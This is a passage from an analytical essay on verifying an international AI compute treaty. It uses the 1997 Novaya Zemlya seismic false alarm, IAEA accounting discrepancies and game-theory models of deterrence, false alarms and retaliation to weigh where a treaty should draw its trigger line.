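Russia denied the test at once. In early September a Foreign Ministry spokesman suggested that the accusation was connected with the US Senate's coming debate over ratifying the test ban, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*. Russia also demanded an apology, as RFE/RL (1997) reported. Its denials were less convincing because an official had earlier admitted to a weapons experiment on the island in 1996, after Moscow had denied breaking its moratorium. That experiment produced no nuclear explosion, so the earlier denial may have been true, but Moscow had left out what the Americans had seen.

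The American government found it harder to clear Russia than to accuse it. The head of the Arlington centre had planned to present its analysis at a scientific meeting in September, including the view that the tremor was most likely an earthquake, but a Defense Department official cancelled the talk after colleagues objected. The official blamed timing, while others privately called the cancellation censorship. Although the CIA had not required positive evidence before warning of a nuclear test, an intelligence official told Smith that it hesitated to call the tremor an earthquake because "we like our judgment to be based on positive evidence".

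The director of the CIA eventually asked four outside experts to review the case. CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), a statement of the outcome for use only if somebody asked, accepted that the tremor "was not nuclear" but said that experts could not be certain whether it was an earthquake or another kind of explosion. Two weeks earlier, panel member Eugene Herrin had told the Washington Post that the tremor was plainly an earthquake. The CIA also defended its speed, saying it had met the short deadlines that policymakers expect when they suspect a nuclear test.

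Sykes, who supported the treaty, inferred from the timing of the leaks that their main motive was to persuade senators that nobody could verify the test ban. Sykes predicted that the treaty would probably fail if officials kept calling the tremor ambiguous. The original alert could have been an honest mistake even if somebody later leaked it for political reasons. A White House official argued that the episode strengthened the case for a treaty that provides for consultations and inspections. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, but these accounts date from 1997, so they cannot show whether the false alarm changed any votes.

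### Between a flag and an accusation

At Tokai the IAEA treated the discrepancy as a question about measurement. In its glossary, "non-compliance" means a state's violation of its obligations, and a shortfall in the accounts is not by itself a violation. In 1997 officials had no such category between an anomaly and a violation. They made a diplomatic protest over the tremor based on what one recipient of the alert called "very high confidence", with no figure for how often such alerts had been wrong.

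The parties to a compute treaty could give that figure in advance. In the worked treaty, inspectors using the 90% line should expect 60 flags a year, about 47 of them false. If the parties published this estimate before the treaty took effect, and the number of flags every year afterwards, a leaked report of one flag would be much less alarming. The IAEA had an agreed error rate at Tokai but kept the discrepancy quiet, so the public first heard of it as a scandal. The agreed rate must also apply equally to every state, or one under suspicion will complain of favouritism, as North Korea did.

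The public accusation over the tremor came too soon. Arlington's analysts needed two days to confirm that the tremor was at sea, and the Air Force had reached the same conclusion by 4 September, so a delay of three weeks would have spared both governments the charge. The investigation at Tokai took too long, because nobody set a deadline and the operator could put off opening the boxes for years. A treaty could set an earliest date for a public accusation and a latest date for letting inspectors in. For AI, the deadline for letting inspectors in should fall before training ends, because a finished model is easy to copy.

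Outsiders could correct the American mistake because Norway and Britain had their own seismic data. The Arlington centre could not say publicly what it thought the tremor was, because the United States and other governments had insisted during the treaty negotiations that it should only distribute data. Governments may want to keep that judgement for themselves, but the rule meant that no neutral body could calm the dispute. An AI inspectorate would need permission to say whether it thinks a flagged model is under the cap. It would also need access to the model, because a third country cannot detect a developer's efficiency from abroad the way Norway could detect a tremor.

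That access depends on cooperation. The team that designed the inspection system at Rokkasho said the most important reason for its success was the "open and full cooperation" of everyone involved. Lyman objects that inspections matter most when a state does not cooperate. The United States was poorly placed to demand that Russia invite foreign observers, because it had rejected a proposal to do so before its own experiments in Nevada. Sykes proposed joint calibration explosions, monitoring stations near the test sites and faster exchange of data, and suggested that all sides consider halting the permitted experiments that others could mistake for tests.

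An alarm is easier to withdraw when nobody has made a public accusation. The IAEA can close a discrepancy once the measurements are good enough, and it reviews each country regularly. Its conclusion on Japan for 2025 came at a board meeting in June 2026, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026). A compute treaty could make every flag lapse after a fixed period unless inspectors presented new evidence, so that no official would have to admit a mistake. The period should start only when the developer lets inspectors test the model, because otherwise a violator could refuse access until the flag lapsed.

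## When the other side reacts: models of cheating and accusation

In the worked treaty, chance decided which of the 200 runs broke the cap, but a real government can choose whether to break it, and its choice will depend partly on where the trigger line is. Game theorists have modelled this kind of choice since the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s. They study whether a line prevents violations as well as how many it catches.

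### When complying pays

*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models a limit on the size of nuclear tests. The inspected state either complies or violates. The inspector measures the test, challenges the state if the reading is above a threshold, and otherwise accepts that it complied. From best to worst, the state ranks the outcomes as an uncaught violation, accepted compliance, a caught violation, and a false accusation. It prefers being caught to being falsely accused because a violator keeps some of what it gained by cheating.

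Suppose these four outcomes are worth 10, 6, 2 and 0 to the state. Let x be the hit rate and y the share of compliant runs that inspectors accept, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

1. Complying brings 6 with probability y and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 6y.
2. Violating brings 2 with probability x and 10 otherwise, so it is worth 10 − 8x.
3. The state complies if 6y is greater than 10 − 8x, or 8x + 6y > 10.

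The difference, 8x + 6y − 10, measures the strength of deterrence. The table applies it to the 200 runs.

| Trigger line | Hit rate (x) | Compliant runs accepted (y) | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0% | 100% | −4.0 |
| 50% | 22% | 99% | −2.3 |
| Flag the 20 largest runs | 57% | 94% | +0.2 |
| 90% | 89% | 75% | +1.6 |
| 99% | 99% | 43% | +0.5 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 0% | −2.0 |

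The central line fails because nearly four in five violators escape. Moving from the 90% line to the 99% line also weakens deterrence, because it raises a violator's chance of being caught by 10 percentage points but a compliant state's chance of being falsely accused by 32. If inspectors flag everything, compliance no longer protects a state from accusation, and a compliant state gets 0 while a violator gets 2.

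The earlier rule for choosing a quantile treated the number of violators as fixed. Under that rule, a drafter who thought a missed violation 99 times as bad as a false alarm needed the 99% line. If the other state has the payoffs above, the same drafter should prefer the 90% line, which deters more strongly and causes fewer than half as many false alarms.

That ranking depends on two of the payoffs. If a flag leads only to a private test, a wrongly flagged state might keep 5 of its 6 points. Deterrence is then +2.9 at the 90% line and +3.3 at the 99% line, and even flagging everything deters violations. Raising the payoff for an uncaught violation also favours a strict line. If it is 30 instead of 10, the 90% line no longer deters violations (−0.6) and the 99% line barely does (+0.2).

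Weissenberger's inspector dislikes false alarms, so it chooses the most lenient threshold that still deters cheating. In the table, that is the line that flags the 20 largest runs, with about 12 false alarms instead of 47. But it only barely deters. If cheating were worth 11 instead of 10, deterrence would fall to −0.2 and the state would cheat. The 90% line would still deter until cheating was worth about 24. Weissenberger acknowledges that small errors near the point where deterrence fails can have very serious consequences and that some extra strictness is natural.

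The inspector must also carry out its threat. But once the state complies, every alarm is false, and an inspector that knows this would rather ignore the alarms. Weissenberger assumes the inspector follows through anyway. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, doubts that a sensible government would accuse a state it believes innocent unless something forces it to.

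*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies the same problem in cyberwarfare. It finds that a defender who can commit to its responses in advance deters more attacks. The best commitment doesn't make every response harsher, and may call for a milder one when the evidence is especially ambiguous. A compute treaty could apply this by requiring an inspection after every flag, whatever the inspectors believe, and reserving accusations for cases with stronger evidence.

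### Compliers, cheats and states in between

An inspector seldom knows the other side's payoffs. Weissenberger handles this by assigning probabilities to three types of state:

- A deterrable state would like to cheat but complies if the line is good enough. The payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0 describe this type.
- A violator cheats whatever the line. If a caught violation were worth 7 instead of 2, deterrence would be −1 even with perfect detection. A trigger line can still catch this state, but it can't change its mind.
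- A complier would rather suffer a false accusation than cheat. Every alarm it sets off is false, so the best policy is to accept all its runs.

For a state that is either a complier or deterrable, Weissenberger derives a simple rule. Put the inspector's payoffs on a scale where accepted compliance is worth 1 and an undetected violation 0, and let u be the value of falsely accusing a compliant state. Checking is better than blind trust if the probability that the state is deterrable exceeds

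(1 − u) × (1 − y).

With u at 0.5, the 90% line is worth having if that probability is above about 13%. For the line that flags only the 20 largest runs, 3% is enough. So a modest line is worthwhile even between fairly friendly states, but a strict one is justified only when there is real suspicion. Weissenberger was writing as the Cold War ended, when some officials who had demanded strict verification were changing their minds. The rule gives one reason why they might have been right to change them.

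A very suspicious inspector might want to challenge every test. Weissenberger considers this equivalent to having no treaty, since the inspector would allege a violation whatever the other side did.

For AI, whether a state can be deterred may depend on how much it keeps from a violation after being caught. At the 90% line, deterrence fails if a caught violator keeps more than about 3.8 of the 10 points. A state that has already copied a finished model could easily keep that much. Stopping a training run early would reduce what the violator keeps, and could lead a state to comply that no line would otherwise deter.

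### Why better evidence can leave more doubt

Suppose inspectors think there is a 30% chance that a state is cheating. Their system catches 80% of violations and raises a false alarm in 10% of compliant cases. In 1,000 such cases, it would flag 240 of the 300 violators and 70 of the 700 compliant states. An alarm should therefore raise the inspectors' estimate of the chance that the state is cheating from 30% to 77% (240/310).

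They then install a better system, which catches 95% of violations and falsely flags 5% of compliant states. The other side knows this and becomes less willing to cheat, so the chance of a violation falls to 5%. In 1,000 cases, the new system flags 47.5 of the 50 violators and 47.5 of the 950 compliant states, on average, so the inspectors can now be only 50% sure that an alarm is correct.

O'Neill proved that this can happen when both sides choose their best strategies. In one example, a better indicator reduces the probability of cheating from 53% to 12%, but the inspector's belief in guilt after an alarm also falls, from 63% to 50%. This makes the decision harder, because accusing and staying silent are now equally good after an alarm, whereas accusing was the better choice with the old indicator. The inspector is still better off because it faces far less cheating.

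Doubt after an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a verification system is bad. In the worked treaty, the 90% line began with a precision of 22%. If nine in ten would-be violators cancelled their runs because of the treaty, precision would fall to about 3%. Almost every flag would then be false, and a critic could wrongly cite that figure as proof that the system had failed.

O'Neill also explains why honest experts can disagree about the same alarm. In the worked treaty, a violator is about 3.5 times as likely as a compliant developer to cross the 90% line. An official who put the chance of a violation at 50% before the alarm should put it at 78% afterward, while one who started at 5% should move to 16%. Arguing over the alarm won't bring their estimates together, but more data about the run might.

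A better indicator can even lead to slightly more cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, a new indicator halves the false-alarm rate of the old one but catches only slightly more violations. The inspector becomes more cautious about accusing, and the probability of cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both sides still prefer the new indicator because it leads to fewer false accusations.

Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in their model, because the defender then trusts an alarm more and is more willing to act on it. They give the example of an apparent Russian attack on a Democratic Party voter database in 2018, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch. Too many mistakes of that kind would make officials slower to respond to a real attack.

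### Retaliation and forgiveness

Treaty partners deal with each other year after year, so the fear of losing future cooperation can also discourage cheating. But a false alarm can end that cooperation even when no one has cheated. Economists studied this problem in cartels, whose members agree to sell less so that prices stay high. Members can't see how much the others sell, only the market price, which falls when someone secretly sells more but also when customers buy less.

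*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that start a price war whenever the price drops below a trigger level, and return to cooperation after a fixed time. If they all follow this rule, nobody cheats, so every price war is a response to a false alarm. But the firms can't agree to ignore low prices, because then cheating would be profitable.

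The same logic gives a rough test for a compute treaty. Suppose inspectors check one run a year, and each alarm leads to T years in which both sides race. For the inspected state, a year of compliance is worth 6, a year of cheating 10 and a year of racing 2. Let f be the yearly chance of an alarm if the state complies and h the chance if it cheats. A compliant state waits an average of 1/f years for a false alarm, so over the long run it averages

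(6 + 2Tf) / (1 + Tf)

a year. A state that always cheats averages (10 + 2Th) / (1 + Th). Complying is better if

T × (h − 2f) > 1.

With these payoffs, no length of retaliation works unless a cheating state is more than twice as likely as a compliant one to set off an alarm. The last row of the next table adds the earlier test, which catches 90% of violators and wrongly fails 10% of compliant models.

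| Trigger line | Shortest retaliation that deters | Average wait for a false alarm | Share of time a compliant state spends in retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 years | 107 years | 4% |
| 90% | 3 years | 4 years | 43% |
| 99% | none is long enough | under 2 years | |
| 90%, then a test | 2 years | 40 years | 5% |

The 99% line fails completely, and the 90% line works only by keeping two innocent states in a race almost half the time. The central line does surprisingly well, because a patient state that cheats every year will eventually be caught. This result assumes that violations can be repeated and that each one is modest. A state that needs only one forbidden model has a 78% chance of avoiding detection under the central line.

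*Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, lists reasons why states misread each other in arms races, including poor intelligence, problems of interpretation and deliberate deception. *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke, 1990) treats maintaining a treaty as tacit bargaining, in which states influence each other through their actions as well as through formal talks. If neither side can be sure why the other has acted, a response to a false alarm can look like a new provocation.

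An unforgiving rule makes this worse. A player using the strategy called Grim cooperates until the other side appears to cheat, then never cooperates again. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) points out that noise will inevitably make such a player permanently hostile. In that paper's simulations, successful strategies restore cooperation quickly after a mistake without letting a persistent cheat exploit them. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) reaches a similar result for patient players who rarely make mistakes. Mistakes are not rare with a 99% line, since more than half of compliant runs set it off.

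Forgiveness also lets some cheating go unpunished. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two apparent defections in a row. At the 90% line, two runs by a compliant state would both be flagged only 6% of the time, compared with 79% for two violating runs. This distinguishes compliance from cheating nearly as well as adding a test would. But the rule lets every state violate once without retaliation, and a state that cheated every other year might never face any. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this pattern by forgiving at random, so a cheat can't know which violation will go unpunished. However, a government would find it hard to explain to its public that it had made the decision at random.

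People may also be less forgiving than they should be in theory. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested Green and Porter's theory in the laboratory and found that permanent price wars described the participants' behaviour better than temporary ones. A treaty should therefore set in advance when any retaliation will end, because governments may not stop by themselves.

### A pact between the United States and China

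The pact Daley sketches would monitor large training runs without capping capability. A jointly governed secretariat would receive tamper-evident records of how chips were used and could request access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences.

Daley's argument suggests that a false alarm could do a state considerable harm even though it leads only to monitoring, which would weaken the case for a very low line. Monitoring may reveal how a laboratory organises its work, how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which sites serve its military. A rival with better AI could later learn more from the stored records. In Weissenberger's terms, these leaks lower the value of being wrongly flagged, so a strict line deters cheating less.

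Daley assumes that both governments would rather be warned of the other's moves than be able to surprise the other. That is plausible if each expects any lead to be small and temporary. If the leading country expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly, it has little reason to join a treaty.

Daley expects the politics of verification to form a loop. States that fear spying restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying. Daley argues this from history, not from a tested model, but one part of it is supported by O'Neill's result that better monitoring can leave more doubt after an alarm. A government that keeps demanding more access until no doubt remains may therefore never be satisfied.

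### Who decides what is adequate

Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Technical evidence can narrow the range of reasonable standards, but politicians must decide how much doubt a government should accept within that range.

During the test-ban debates, scientists knew that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity would muffle its tremor, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Both sides could cite real science. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and called any remaining risk unacceptable, while supporters stressed how hard cavity testing would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

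Opponents of a compute treaty would have an even simpler way to undermine it. They could accept the treaty in principle and ask only that its line cover 99.9% of developers instead of 99%. Daley calls such demands "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". In the worked treaty, this change would put the line at 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, below all 200 declared runs, so inspectors would flag everyone and deterrence would fall to −2.

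American officials have used verification this way before. Krass (1985) recounts in *Verification* that President Nixon told his negotiators to ask for on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The chief negotiator later wrote that Nixon must have known the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse. Officials in the Reagan administration claimed that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and an analysis Krass quotes found that many of them opposed any such ban.

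Krass adds that most proposals raise real problems of verification, so critics of a treaty aren't necessarily acting in bad faith. O'Neill compared a 1987 White House list of twelve Soviet violations or likely violations with a reply from the Arms Control Association, which favours arms control. Half of the disputes were purely about facts, such as the yields of underground tests. The rest involved the meaning of the treaties or other questions, and better instruments alone could not have resolved them.

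Daley recommends joint tests of monitoring systems before governments commit to positions. The tests would use threats that both sides agreed on and would publish margins of error, so an opponent who wanted a stricter standard would have to point to tested evidence. An international group of seismologists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban. Daley also wants "filterability", meaning that monitors can separate evidence of compliance from secrets and that the inspected state can check what the monitors kept. Whether this can work against a rival government is still conjecture.

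### Where the models fit AI badly

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an AI pause between two rival powers. A country gets 3.2 from a secret breakout that succeeds, 2.5 from mutual restraint, and 1.0 from either an open race or a breakout that is caught. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a breakout. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan assumes that findings are always true.

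If false alarms also end in a race and occur a quarter of the time, as at the 90% line, the necessary chance of detection rises to 49%. With such false alarms included, deterrence comes to −0.2 at the 50% line, +0.9 at the 90% line, +0.6 at the 99% line and zero if inspectors flag everything. The ranking is the same as with the earlier payoffs, although Gan chose these figures for a different purpose.

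Gan's model also includes time, which Weissenberger's and O'Neill's leave out. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so the later a country breaks out, the less time it needs to catch up with the frozen leader. In the main example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months two years later. Detection has to become faster to leave time for a response, and after about 19 months, detecting a violation fast enough costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months.

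The threat to resume racing may not be believable either. Gan also runs the model with an 80% risk that a race ends in catastrophe. In that case, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout during the first six months of the pause, so no amount of monitoring deters one. Firms in a price war lose money, but they can expect to survive and cooperate again. If an AI race could be fatal or give one side a permanent advantage, the repeated-game results are much less applicable.

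An inspected party that decides to violate can also choose how. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes an inspection game by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir in which a violator picks the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly argues that the chance of catching a cheat under an AI agreement is roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest point. Under a compute treaty, that point is just below the trigger line, where the hit rate is zero and deterrence is negative however few false alarms there are.

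The models also assume that a state knows whether it is cheating, but some violations will be accidents. Punishment can't deter a mistake, though it can lead developers to stay further below the cap, which means giving up some lawful projects.

A large state would also declare many runs, and each is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a state declares ten runs a year, with the same mix of sizes as in the worked treaty, and any flag leads to an accusation. If all ten comply, the chance that none crosses the 90% line is about 5%. The state will probably be accused whether or not it cheats, so deterrence drops from +1.6 to −1.7. If an accusation requires a failed test as well as a flag, a compliant state avoids accusation 77% of the time and deterrence is +1.4. At this line, the test is therefore necessary for deterrence as well as saving inspectors work.

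Two-player models may become less useful as training gets cheaper. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that more actors can break an agreement as the compute needed for a violation falls. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, if one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, so they attack more often too. Truthful declarations would prevent this for declared runs, because each declaration names the developer. But if inspectors can visit only a few developers a year and concentrate on the most suspect, the others have less reason to comply.
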